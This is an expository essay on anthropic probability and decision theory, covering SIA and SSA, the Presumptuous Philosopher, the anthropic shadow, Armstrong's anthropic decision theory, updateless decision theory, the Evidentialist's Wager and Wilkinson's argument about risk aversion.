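Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment in which physicists have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates. Both say the universe is finite, but it contains a trillion trillion observers on the first theory and a trillion trillion trillion on the second. The ordinary evidence favours neither. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to test them when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely to be true. Knowing one's birth rank would cancel this shift towards the second theory, but nobody knows their place among all the observers in the universe.

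The philosopher's confidence would affect decisions. Suppose that relying on the wrong theory would cost $1 billion. Someone who thought the theories equally likely would pay up to $500 million for the experiment, but the philosopher would pay at most a tenth of a cent.

Carlsmith agrees that this is a bad result, but argues that we should consider accepting it. He suggests that nobody should be certain of SIA. If the philosopher gave SSA a 10% chance of being the right rule and took a weighted average of the two answers, she would put the first theory at about 5% and pay up to $50 million. Carlsmith also thinks it a little unfair to picture her losing bet after bet to the physicists, because if SIA is right, she will almost certainly win.

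His more important reply is that SSA leads to the same kind of confidence. Suppose that on both theories we are at the centre of a sphere of inhabited space, that everyone else can tell that they are not, and that the sphere is far more populous on the second theory. SIA is now neutral, because the number of people with our evidence is the same. Under SSA, we would be a far smaller fraction of all observers if the second theory were true, so a follower of SSA should tell the physicists not to bother because the first theory is almost certainly right. The Doomsday argument has the same structure. (Armstrong avoids both results by choosing a policy for all copies at once instead of assigning anthropic probabilities.)

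Carlsmith also doubts that any theory can keep the attractive answers of SIA without the philosopher's. If Beauty should favour tails by two to one because it would mean two awakenings, she should presumably favour it by a trillion to one if it would mean a trillion. The philosopher is only applying that reasoning to physics. The main difficulty in rejecting her conclusion seems to be that a thirder has to find some number of awakenings at which the argument stops working, and no number looks special.

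SIA is harder to defend when the universe might be infinite. If there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many people with your evidence, SIA makes you certain that it does. Bostrom objects that this is an open scientific question, which nobody can settle by reasoning alone. Carlsmith grants that the certainty is a problem, and adds that SIA then gives you no way to tell which infinite universe you are in, because it multiplies the probability of each one by infinity. SSA has trouble too. In many infinite cases it divides one infinite number by another, and if you know your place within a finite group, it makes you certain that the universe is finite. Carlsmith concludes that the practical implications of SIA are unclear, which is a serious limitation in a rule meant to supply probabilities for decisions.

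### Reference classes and Adam's deer

Beauty's credence under SSA depended on who else was in the reference class, and the same problem arises with other species. Suppose God creates one human and nine chimpanzees on heads, and ten humans on tails. You are human. If chimpanzees belong in your reference class, your credence in heads should be 1/11, and if they don't, it should be 1/2. Carlsmith says in an earlier essay, *Learning from the fact that you exist*, that this case alone is enough to put him off SSA. The Doomsday argument also depends on the choice of reference class. If most future people would be digital minds, and digital minds are outside the class, a long future no longer makes your position unusual.

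Bostrom compares the choice of reference class to the choice of prior probabilities. Reasonable people can disagree about both, but strong evidence will often lead them to the same conclusion. Carlsmith accepts that this helps somewhat, but he thinks a theory is worse if it needs a second subjective choice in addition to the priors, especially one that nobody can explain.

Stranger cases arise when people can decide how many others will exist. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom imagines Adam and Eve as the only two people so far. They know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. To avoid hunting, they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Ordinarily, the chance of such a deer is one in 10,000. But if no deer comes, Adam will have been one of the first two people out of more than two billion,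 and the chance of that is under one in a billion. SSA therefore favours the deer by at least 100,000 to 1, so Adam can wait for it instead of hunting.

Bostrom denies that this gives Adam magical powers. Adam's resolution indicates that a deer will come but doesn't cause it to, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. Bostrom adds that if a real Adam had tried this, almost certainly no deer would have come. We can say so because we know billions of people came after him. Adam doesn't know that, so his belief would be rational but mistaken.

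This answers the charge of magic, but Adam still gets bad advice. Suppose that hunting lowers his utility by 1 and a day without food lowers it by 100. Once he has made the resolution, he thinks the chance of no deer is about 0.001%, so staying at home has an expected loss of only 0.001. Even a causal decision theorist with these beliefs would stay at home. An evidential theorist would go further and make the resolution to receive the good news. Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which a boulder is rolling towards a puppy and you can resolve that, if it doesn't swerve, you will press a button that creates a trillion people. Someone who accepted both SSA and EDT would pay for access to the button.

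SIA has a milder version of the problem. Suppose a machine will make a trillion copies of you in sealed rooms if the boulder swerves. Once you are in such a room, under SIA you should be confident that it swerved. But before you go in, you should expect the boulder to roll straight on, so you have no reason to build the machine to save the puppy.

Bostrom finds some of these consequences of SSA unacceptable. *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom 2000) proposes a revised version in which the reference class changes with a person's evidence, which he says avoids the paradoxes and the Doomsday argument. Carlsmith tests the idea on a coin toss that creates one person in a red jacket on heads, and one person in a red jacket plus a million in blue jackets on tails. Bostrom wants your credence in heads to be 1/2 in the dark and still 1/2 after you see that your jacket is red.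 This works if, once the lights are on, your reference class contains only people who know that their jackets are red. But suppose the toss creates a million people either way, all in red on heads and only one in red on tails. Seeing a red jacket should then make you almost certain of heads, but the same narrow class would keep your credence at 1/2.

Bostrom wants a wider reference class for that second case, but the only apparent reason to switch is the wish for a particular answer. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* goes further and argues that every view other than SIA has to accept the Doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

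### The anthropic shadow

Disasters that wipe out all observers leave nobody to record them. Suppose that asteroids strike half of all planets like ours, and that nine out of ten strikes prevent observers from ever evolving. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 are never struck, and 50 are struck but still evolve observers. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have a strike in their geological record, even though asteroids struck half of all the planets. This under-representation of past catastrophes is called the anthropic shadow. It is strongest for the deadliest events and does not affect events too small to threaten observers.

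Correcting for the anthropic shadow raises estimates of risk. Suppose the strike rate is the same on every planet and is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. Our planet has no recorded strike.

| True rate | Inhabited planets per 1,000 | Inhabited planets with no strike |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 | 500 |
| 10% | 910 | 900 |

Without a correction, you compare 500 with 900 and give the high rate a probability of 36%. To correct for the shadow, you count only planets that have someone to look at the record. A clean record is then almost as likely at the high rate (500 out of 550) as at the low one (900 out of 910), so the probability of the high rate rises to 48%. If the danger continues at the same rate, the chance of a strike in the next period of equal length is 24% without the correction and 29% with it. A defence that costs 27 units and prevents a loss of 100 is therefore worth buying only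 if the correction is right.

SIA gives the uncorrected figure, while SSA gives the corrected one if there are many such planets and all their inhabitants are in the reference class. If ours is the only planet, SSA also gives 36%, because both rules then only discard the worlds in which nobody exists.

Christopher King, in a 2023 post on LessWrong, calls the anthropic shadow "reflectively inconsistent", meaning that a person who could plan ahead would choose not to follow this reasoning later. In the asteroid example, a planner chooses a policy for the 1,000 planets before any strikes occur. If every inhabited planet with a clean record buys the defence, the policy gains 500 × (50 − 27) = 11,500 units at the high rate and loses 900 × (27 − 10) = 15,300 at the low rate. With even odds, it loses 1,900 units on average. The planner would therefore tell the survivors not to buy, but survivors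 who correct for the shadow will buy anyway. The correction misleads them because it ignores that a high rate leaves fewer survivors for the defence to help.

That objection assumes the planner cares about the total across all planets. If she cares only about how well the average inhabited planet does, the same policy gains about 2 units, and she would want the survivors to make the correction.

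## The view that one policy for all copies makes anthropic probabilities unnecessary

The planner who chose a policy for a thousand planets didn't have to decide how confident a survivor should be about the strike rate. She needed only the initial odds, the number of planets that would follow her policy, and a view on whether the total or the average matters. Armstrong builds a general theory, anthropic decision theory, on this approach. He argues that Beauty can decide what to do without settling whether her credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3.

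His case against anthropic probabilities is that the usual reasons for having probabilities no longer single out one number. If Beauty goes through the experiment many times, the coin lands heads in half of the experiments, but only a third of her awakenings follow heads, and either fraction could count as the long-run frequency. Rewarding her for accuracy doesn't single out one number either. If she states a probability for heads at each awakening and is scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true result, she should say 1/3 to get the best total score over all awakenings, but 1/2 to get the best average score per awakening within each experiment.

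Dutch book arguments, which show that people with incoherent beliefs will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, have the same gap. They can't establish which credence Beauty should have until she has decided how much she minds a loss at her other awakening. Her credence alone wouldn't determine her choice anyway, because a causal decision theorist who follows SIA and an evidential decision theorist who follows SSA generally act alike.

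### A ticket that pays on tails

Armstrong uses only what halfers and thirders agree on: the coin's objective chance of 1/2, Beauty's utility function, and the fact that she will decide the same way at every awakening. Suppose that each time the researchers wake her, they offer her a ticket that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Her utility is linear in money. Suppose too that she wants the money for a cause, and doesn't care which awakening earns it. On Sunday she can see that a policy of buying loses £x on heads. On tails she will buy twice and gain 2(1 − x), so the policy is worth

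½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

This is positive if the price is below £2/3. If she cares instead about the average over her awakenings, the two gains on tails count as one:

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

Now she should buy only if the price is below 50p. At 60p, a policy of buying raises the expected total by 10p but lowers the expected average by 10p.

Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), an earlier version of the theory, gives a case where averaging over one's own awakenings makes sense. Beauty takes her winnings as chocolate, eats it at once, and cares only about remembering the pleasure afterwards. Because of the drug, she will remember only one awakening, however many she had.

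The Beauty who pays up to £2/3 and the one who pays up to £1/2 agree that the coin is fair, and they agree about what will happen on heads and on tails. They disagree about whether gaining 40p twice is better than gaining it once, and no evidence about the coin or the day could settle that. Someone who saw only their bets might mistake the first for a thirder and the second for a halfer.

When Sleeping Beauty wakes, she still needs a reason to carry out the plan she made on Sunday. Under Armstrong's principle of anthropic diachronic consistency, an agent can commit her future self to a decision unless that self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Someone whose preferences shift predictably may lose money by selling something today and buying it back for more tomorrow.

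In the incubator version, nobody exists beforehand to make a plan, so Armstrong adds a principle of irrelevant outside details. If two problems have the same agents, choices, probabilities and consequences, the agents should decide the same way, whatever the problems' histories. He imagines that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday and someone offers to sell her the memories back while she decides about the ticket. She shouldn't buy them, because they wouldn't help her choose. The copies in the incubator should therefore act as an earlier Beauty would have planned.

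### Whom the copies care about

Beauty's highest price for the ticket depends on whom she includes in her average. If she averages over her copies and N other people, it is (2N + 2)/(3N + 4). That is £1/2 with no outsiders, about 57p with one and about 65p with ten, and it approaches £2/3 as N grows. These prices equal the credences in tails that SSA gives when N outsiders are in the reference class. Armstrong concludes that SSA's problem with reference classes closely resembles a familiar one in average utilitarianism, whose advice changes with the population it covers. The problem is easier to accept in average utilitarianism, because people can give reasons for caring about one group and not another, whereas nobody has explained why chimpanzees should or shouldn't be in a reference class.

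Selfish copies are harder to handle, because they want different things and Sunday's Beauty can't plan on behalf of them all. Armstrong calls the two possible people in the incubator Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads the incubator creates one of them, with equal probability, and on tails it creates both. A "physically selfish" Sleeping Beauty puts no value on a world that contains only Snow White. A "psychologically selfish" one identifies with whoever exists on heads, since that person has the same mind, but on tails she cares only about herself.

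| What the buyer cares about | Value of buying at £x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Total winnings | 1 − 1.5x | £2/3 |
| Average winnings per copy | ½ − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, psychologically | ½ − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, physically | ½ − 0.75x | £2/3 |

To turn these sums into advice, Armstrong needs a further principle, called "irrelevant inside details". Under this principle, agents should decide the same way in any two situations that have the same setup, the same possible joint decisions, and the same payoffs to each agent from each joint decision. The psychologically selfish buyer has the same payoffs as the averager, so they should make the same choice. The physically selfish buyer has half the payoffs of the totaller, so they should also choose alike. A causal theorist could object that reasoning about joint decisions relies on evidential reasoning without saying so. Armstrong replies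 that even causal theorists would want other people, and their own future copies, to follow the principle.

Selfish agents also change their minds when they find out who they are. Suppose the researchers will offer a ticket that pays £1 on heads, but only to the person in Room 1. A psychologically selfish copy is sure to be in Room 1 on heads and has a 50% chance of being there on tails, so in advance she would commit to paying up to £2/3. Once she learns that she is in Room 1, she will pay only up to £1/2, because she would certainly bear any loss on tails. Armstrong accepts that she must either stick to her commitment or risk exploitation.

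The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a more damaging case in reply to the 2011 post. An experimenter takes a hundred people off the street, tosses a coin, tells ninety-nine of them how it landed and tells one the opposite. You hear "heads". You should surely pay nearly 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But suppose being selfish means averaging over the people who might be you, which here means those who heard "heads". If the ticket costs x dollars, each of them gains 1 − x on heads and loses x on tails, so you would pay only 50 cents. In an infinite universe, where someone makes every possible observation, an agent who averaged this way would never learn anything from evidence. Armstrong pointed out that averaging over all hundred people gives the right answer of 99 cents, but Dai's complaint was that the Room 1 case had used the narrower average. The method works much less well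 for agents who each want the money than for agents who share a goal, where it works well.

### Agents who are not quite identical

Real agents are rarely exact copies, so the 2017 paper extends the theory with "linkings", which are restrictions on the combinations of choices two agents can make, such as "we will choose alike". A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In the twins' prisoner's dilemma, two players who both believe they will choose alike will both cooperate, so the belief is true. If they both believe they will choose differently, they will both defect, which makes that belief false. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the objective chances.

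Suppose each awakened Beauty has an independent 50% chance of valuing the ticket at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. The two can assume they will choose alike if the price is below about 67p or above about 72p. Between those prices, they can't assume this because their tastes might lead them to choose differently. Armstrong doesn't claim that rationality requires this part of the theory. Agents who differ may also disagree about how to share the gains from cooperating, and he leaves that bargaining problem open.

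### The philosopher and Doomsday as bets

In Armstrong's version of the Presumptuous Philosopher, the larger universe has a trillion trillion times as many observers as the smaller one, and a trillion trillion philosophers instead of one. Ordinary evidence favours neither universe. A philosopher who wants the greatest total benefit for everyone will bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. He still thinks the two universes are equally likely, but he accepts these odds because, if the larger universe is real, a trillion trillion philosophers win the same bet. Armstrong thinks this is no stranger than maximising expected utility in other cases where the utilities are large and the probabilities very small.

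The paper's claim that a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, because he gains nothing from the others' winnings, is true only of psychological selfishness. By Armstrong's own classification, a physically selfish philosopher would bet as the altruist does, since he is far less likely to exist in the smaller universe. The altruist's long odds also depend on each philosopher collecting a separate prize. If all the philosophers in a universe shared one prize, he would bet at even odds.

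For the Doomsday argument, Armstrong offers a choice between two £1 coupons, one that pays if an event happens that would ensure humanity's survival and one that pays if an unrelated event of the same probability happens. A total utilitarian is indifferent between them. An average utilitarian prefers the unrelated coupon, because it might pay in a world where humanity dies out early, and £1 raises the average more when fewer people ever live.

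The same calculation reproduces the donor's choice between a long-term project worth 100 units and immediate aid worth 10. With a 5% chance that only 200 billion people will ever live and a 95% chance of 200 trillion, a total utilitarian compares 0.95 × 100 = 95 with 10 and funds the project. An average utilitarian divides each benefit by the number of people who will ever live, so a unit counts 1,000 times as much in the smaller world. She compares 95 with 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 × 1,000 = 509.5 and funds the aid. The project would have to yield more than 536 units for her to fund it, the same threshold as under SSA. Her probability of extinction is still 5%, however, and Armstrong calls her choice a quirk of average utilitarianism.

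He adds that the method can still give answers in some cases where there are infinitely many observers and SIA and SSA break down. For example, it can do so when the agents' utilities are bounded.

### Psy-Kosh's problem

Plans and updated beliefs can conflict even when no one is copied. A LessWrong commenter known as Psy-Kosh devised an example, and *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives it in a simple form. Ten people who all want to help the same charity sit in separate rooms. An organiser tosses a fair coin and randomly picks one of them as a "decider" on heads, or nine of them on tails. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider then says yes or no. If all the deciders say yes, the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say no, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

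Before the toss, a policy of saying yes is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550, so the group should agree to say no and collect $700. But suppose you then learn that you are a decider. You had a 10% chance of this on heads and a 90% chance on tails, so you should now be 90% confident of tails. If the other deciders will answer as you do, yes seems to be worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910, more than the $700 for no. Every decider can reason this way, and groups that do will raise $150 less per game on average than groups that stick to the plan.

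The 90% is correct. It is the same update one would make if the organiser drew a coloured ball from an urn with the same odds. Several commenters look for the mistake in the step from 90% to $910. One points out that nine of the ten people will lean towards the true result, but that on heads the one person who leans the wrong way is the only decider. Another proposes that each decider should count only an equal share of the donation. On tails there are nine deciders, so yes is worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000/9 = $110, and no is worth 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × $700/9 = $140. No is then the better choice, as it is for the group. A decider who counts the full $1,000 may be using the same fact twice, once as evidence for tails and once as influence over all nine answers.

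A variant from the discussion of Armstrong's 2011 post makes the diagnosis more convincing. Suppose each decider keeps a separate payment, with the same amounts as before, and cares only about that payment. In advance, a policy of yes is worth 0.05 × $100 + 0.45 × $1,000 = $455 to each person, and a policy of no is worth 0.5 × $700 = $350. Each person has an even chance of being a decider, so learning that they are one doubles these values to $910 and $700. The plan and the updated belief therefore both favour yes. Updating goes wrong in the charity version because nine deciders share one donation.

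A causal theorist has a different problem, because once she knows she is a decider, she takes the others' answers as given. If she expects them to say yes, yes is worth $910 and no $70. If she expects them to say no, yes is worth $10 and no $700. She should therefore give whichever answer she expects from the others, which could leave a group of causal theorists stuck on either one. Choosing one policy for everybody avoids this problem.

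### Updateless decision theory

Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, a more general theory that Wei Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai models an agent as a computer program that has to choose an output for each input, which contains all its memories and observations. The world is a larger program that may run the agent in several places, such as once for each copy and once inside a predictor. The agent has a prior over the programs that the world might be and a utility for each way they might run. For each possible output, it estimates how all those programs would run if it gave that output, then picks the output with the highest expected utility.

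It never uses what it has observed to set a world's probability to zero. If nobody in a world receives this input and nothing else there depends on the output, that world contributes the same amount to every option, so it cancels just as the donor's fixed background B did.

Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced earlier in 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Suppose you start with $100. If your policy is to pay, you end with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If your policy is to refuse, you keep $100 either way. An updateless agent therefore pays even when the coin has already landed heads. Paying is the better policy if it raises the chance of a favourable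 prediction by more than one percentage point, so the predictor needn't be very good.

In most situations the theory gives the same answers as ordinary updating. Dai describes an urn with five red and five white balls, from which someone draws one ball at a time while the program states the probability that each will be red. If the first ball is red, the best policy is to say 4/9 for the second, as a Bayesian would. A prediction made after a red first ball can only affect the score in worlds where the first ball was red, so the policy that is best overall is also best within those worlds. The two methods can give different answers when a response to one observation affects payoffs in worlds where the agent observes something else, as with the mugger's prediction, or when several people's answers determine one payoff.

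Dai later found a flaw in this first version. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates it with a coin that someone shows to the agent before asking it to choose $10 or $20. The questioner also simulates what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the answers differ. An agent that picks each output separately may settle for $10 if it expects its counterpart to say $10, much as causal deciders can get stuck on the worse answer in Psy-Kosh's problem. In the corrected version, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states formally, the agent first finds the best complete mapping f from inputs to outputs:

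EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of all the programs, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f. The agent then takes the action that the best f assigns to its actual input, so it always chooses $20.

The formula's M has to assign probabilities to the results of computations that one hasn't carried out, and nobody has a full theory of how to do that. Dai has also become less sure that the theory resolves anthropic questions. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he doubts that rival approaches to anthropic reasoning are just different preferences, and wonders where such preferences would come from. People also seem to have selfish preferences, which the theory can't represent because its utility function covers whole histories and doesn't mark any person in them as "me". If Beauty has never considered whether she values total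 or average winnings, the theory helps her no more than a choice between SIA and SSA would.

### Why serve a prior you no longer hold?

Anyone facing the mugger can object that the coin has landed heads, so they will not receive the $10,000 and paying would only lose them $100. DiGiovanni defends updating on the same grounds.

The objection has little force against the ticket prices. Beauty's plan doesn't require a sacrifice for a world she knows is unreal, because she can't rule out either heads or tails when she wakes, and she knew on Sunday that she wouldn't be able to. The objection has more force in Psy-Kosh's problem, where a decider can rule out every case in which somebody else was the sole decider. Those cases make up 45 of the 50 percentage points of heads' initial probability, and the plan to say no is best only if she still gives them weight.

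*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* examines what might persuade someone who doesn't already choose updatelessly. One motivation is commitment, because anyone who expects to meet muggers and predictors has good reason to resolve now to act as she would have wanted to commit herself to act. But this gives no reason to an agent who is "born into" the problem and first thinks about it when the mugger asks for money. Whether the motivation applies may also depend on timing. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent made her resolution, a resolution made on causal grounds wouldn't cover the case, because it couldn't have influenced the forecast, but one made on evidential grounds could still cover it.

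An agent might instead care about what happens in the other branch, perhaps because she thinks it exists. Then her payment is evidence that a counterpart there receives $10,000, and an evidential theorist has reason to pay even if she was born into the problem. This argument fails if the mugger bets on a digit of π instead of a coin. If the trillionth digit is even, there is no world in which it is odd, and so no counterpart who could benefit.

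She might also suspect that she is a simulation inside the predictor, in which case paying could cause the real person to win. That would persuade a causal theorist too. But she would need a probability that she is the simulation, and Armstrong hoped to do without such probabilities. The post treats a less direct argument as the strongest, namely that theories which update on self-locating evidence rely on dubious anthropic rules and are open to Dutch books. It leaves open whether updating can be saved from these problems.

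The hardest case for updateless choice is one that requires an enormous sacrifice. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* adapts an example from MacAskill. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times has left you two boxes. If it predicted that you would take the right-hand box, it put a bomb in the left-hand one. Taking the right-hand box covers your living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. You can see a bomb in the left-hand box. Under the prior, a policy of taking the left-hand box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking the right-hand box almost certainly leads to hours of cleaning. If you would accept that tiny risk to avoid the cleaning, updateless choice requires you to take the box with the bomb in it.

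Many philosophers consider this a refutation. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection to a close relative of Dai's theory. He argues that in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though people who take one box usually end up richer.

The commitment-theory post gives up the claim that taking the bomb is rational now. It recommends a general commitment, made as early as possible, to act as one would have wanted to commit, and treats keeping it as loyalty to one's past self. This makes the behaviour easier to understand but concedes most of the objection. A person who never made the commitment has no such loyalty to keep, so the post's argument gives her no reason to take the left-hand box.

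## The view that correlated choices elsewhere count as results of your own

An evidential decision theorist can take distant choices into account without acting as if bound by a commitment she never made. If people elsewhere tend to choose as she does, her choice is evidence about theirs, so she counts what their choices are likely to bring about, given hers, among the results of her own action. A causal decision theorist does not count these distant results.

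In a small world the difference hardly matters outside puzzles about predictors and twins. But the universe is probably very large, and millions of people, or creatures who reason like people, may face decisions much like hers. If they all share her values and she wants the highest expected total, she chooses as she would have anyway. Her choice can change if she is unsure whether EDT is right, if she dislikes risk, or if some of them have different values.

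### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist who is unsure which decision theory is right should usually act on EDT, even if she thinks CDT is far more likely to be correct. They use the version of Newcomb's problem with a life-saving cure and suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| | Ten doses in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 10 lives | 0 lives |
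| Take both boxes | 11 lives | 1 life |

Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, so one box is better by 8.8. Under CDT, taking both is better by 1. Suppose the altruist has 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, and weights each theory's margin by her credence in it. One box then scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and both boxes score 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she takes both. EDT's margin would have to be 11.25 times as large to produce a tie.

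Other people can make EDT's margin that large, even if they aren't copies of her. Suppose that others face the same problem, and that her taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by one percentage point. Each of them adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to EDT's margin and nothing to CDT's. With 1,025 such people, EDT's margin is 8.8 + 90.2 = 99 lives, which gives an exact tie if she has 1% confidence in EDT. With any more, she should take one box. If she gave EDT a probability of one in a million, a tie would take about 11.4 million people. MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers easy to reach, and cite an estimate by Bostrom that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

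Few of those people will ever face a choice involving a predictor and a box of medicine. The authors reply that an altruist has no reason to treat this problem differently from any other in which the two theories disagree, so the argument should apply wherever many people face similar choices. The argument does depend on altruism, because someone who wanted the cure only for her own family would gain nothing from the doses strangers receive, and EDT's margin would stay at 8.8.

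The argument also depends on hedging between theories. A person could instead follow "My Favourite Theory" and act on whichever theory she thinks most likely. MacAskill and colleagues challenge this approach with two cases. In the first, the opaque box holds a million doses or nothing, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. CDT favours taking both boxes to get the gum, but most people would presumably leave it. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds either a million doses and the gum or nothing. With a near-perfect predictor, EDT favours taking only the opaque box to get the gum, but taking both seems wiser. Neither theory supports both reactions, but someone who weighs the stakes under each theory will have both.

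They add a case in which a book from the far future proves which decision theory is correct and costs $5. Someone already convinced of evidential or causal decision theory would do better to save the $5 and take one box or both, respectively. But with up to ten lives at stake, it seems reckless for someone who is unsure to refuse to buy the book. These cases make hedging look sensible, but they rest on intuitions, and a committed causal theorist could insist that the person who leaves the gum is just making a small mistake.

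### Are the stakes comparable?

Anyone who hedges needs to measure both theories' stakes on the same scale. This is notoriously hard for moral theories. Someone torn between a view that counts lives and a view that forbids killing has no obvious way to tell how many lives one forbidden killing is worth. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare, because EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use. Both can assign the same values to outcomes, so a margin of 99 lives under EDT is 99 times as large as a margin of one life under CDT.

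A critic could object that this scale is biased towards EDT, and could compare it to one way of weighing total against average utilitarianism. If we assume that those two views agree about how much is at stake when only one person exists, then in a world of a billion people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare matters a billion times as much under the total view as under the average view. Anyone unsure between the two would nearly always end up following the total view, and some philosophers take this as a reason not to compare them that way. MacAskill and colleagues answer that their scale sometimes favours CDT. In their "evil twin" case, where the twin's donations cancel half of the agent's, CDT's margin is $10,000 and EDT's is $4,800.

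That answer is only partly convincing. It shows that the scale doesn't favour EDT by definition, but the paper also argues that cases like the evil twin are rare. In practice, then, EDT would still outweigh CDT almost everywhere, which is what the critic found suspicious. An agent who instead scaled the theories so that each had the same total stake in a decision would follow the one she found more probable, however many people her choice was correlated with. The objection to this scaling is that it ignores how many people live, which is what she cares about.

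An infinite universe raises a different problem, because infinitely many people receive a dose whichever way the agent chooses. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing the expected number of lives saved within larger and larger regions around her. As in the finite case, they assume that people who choose as she does outnumber those who tend to choose the opposite. EDT's margin then grows without limit while CDT's stays at one life, so any confidence in EDT above zero is enough to favor EDT's choice. But the ranking now depends on where people are, which conflicts with the plausible principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. MacAskill and colleagues claim only that people who want to be able to compare most infinite worlds will probably hold a view that supports the Wager.

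### Why an evidential theorist may have to accept risk

Someone who is certain of EDT does not need to hedge, but correlated choices may still change what she should do if she is cautious. Wilkinson compares rescuing one person for sure with spinning a roulette wheel that has a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 38 people. The gamble saves slightly more people on average (38/37, or about 1.03), but many would prefer the certain rescue.

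There are two common ways to represent that preference. One is a utility function such as the square root of the number of people saved. The certain rescue then has a utility of 1, and the gamble has an expected utility of √38/37, or about 0.17. The other is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which leaves the value of lives unchanged and shrinks the probabilities. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², a 1 in 37 chance counts as 1 in 1,369, and the gamble is worth 38/1,369, or about 0.03.

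Now suppose that n people in distant places face this choice and all choose alike, each with a separate wheel. An evidential theorist compares n certain rescues with n spins. By the law of large numbers, the average number of people saved per spin approaches 1.03 as n grows, so with enough spins the gamblers will almost certainly save more people. Even a cautious person should then prefer that they all gamble.

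How many people this takes depends heavily on the kind of caution. For the square-root utility, a standard approximation puts the expected utility of n spins at about

√(1.027n) × (1 − 4.5/n)

This has to exceed √n, the utility of n certain rescues. It does once n passes about 340, or about 360 if the approximation includes smaller terms.

For r(p) = p², there is a helpful way to see what the rule does. The square of the probability of reaching some total is the probability that two separate batches of n spins would both reach it. The risk-weighted value is therefore the average result of the worse of two batches. If the totals roughly follow a normal distribution, this is about

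1.027n − 3.48√n

and it exceeds n only when n is above about 16,500.

| People choosing alike | Certain rescue, √v | Gamble, √v | Certain rescue, p² | Gamble, p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 1,000 | 917 |
| 20,000 | 141.4 | 143.3 | 20,000 | 20,049 |

Wilkinson writes that both kinds of caution favour the gamble by 1,000 repetitions, which is right for the square root but not for p². A companion paper, *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, contains a larger error of the same sort. In it, Wilkinson compares curing one person's blindness for sure with a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people, and concludes that someone with r(p) = p² needs 11 repetitions to prefer the gamble. But 11 is how many gambles it takes for her to prefer them to a *single* certain cure. It takes about 320,000 for her to prefer them to an equal number of certain cures.

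The corrected numbers would be a serious problem for an argument about the choices one person makes in a lifetime. They matter less here, because a universe with 1,000 correlated people could easily have a million.

Some people would still refuse the gamble. Suppose someone's utility from saving v people is 1 − 2^(−v), so that each extra rescue adds half as much as the one before. They prefer the option with the lower average value of 2^(−v), which is 0.5 for the certain rescue and about 0.973 for the gamble. With n independent repetitions, these averages become 0.5ⁿ and 0.973ⁿ, so the certain rescue is better for every n. A cautious person can also keep preferring the safer of two options that save the same number on average. And however many people there are, someone with an extreme enough version of p², such as p to a high power, will need more before accepting the gamble.

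Wilkinson therefore relies on the possibility that infinitely many people face the same choice, which several leading cosmological theories imply. As we look at ever larger regions, the gamblers will, with probability 1, eventually pull ahead of those who choose the certain rescue and stay ahead. If we rank infinite worlds in this way, the gamble is certain to turn out better, and no sensible form of caution favours an option that is certain to turn out worse. Someone who thinks the universe is only possibly infinite could still reject the gamble by putting an upper limit on utility or ignoring small probabilities. Wilkinson thinks this would require an implausibly extreme attitude to risk, because the probability of an infinite universe is not small.

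### When the gambles stand or fall together

The argument assumes that value is additive (the goodness of the world is the sum of the good in each place) and impartial (a rescue a billion light years away counts as much as one next door). A person who cares mainly about her own community can stay cautious. Wilkinson accepts this but thinks the position is hard to defend ethically.

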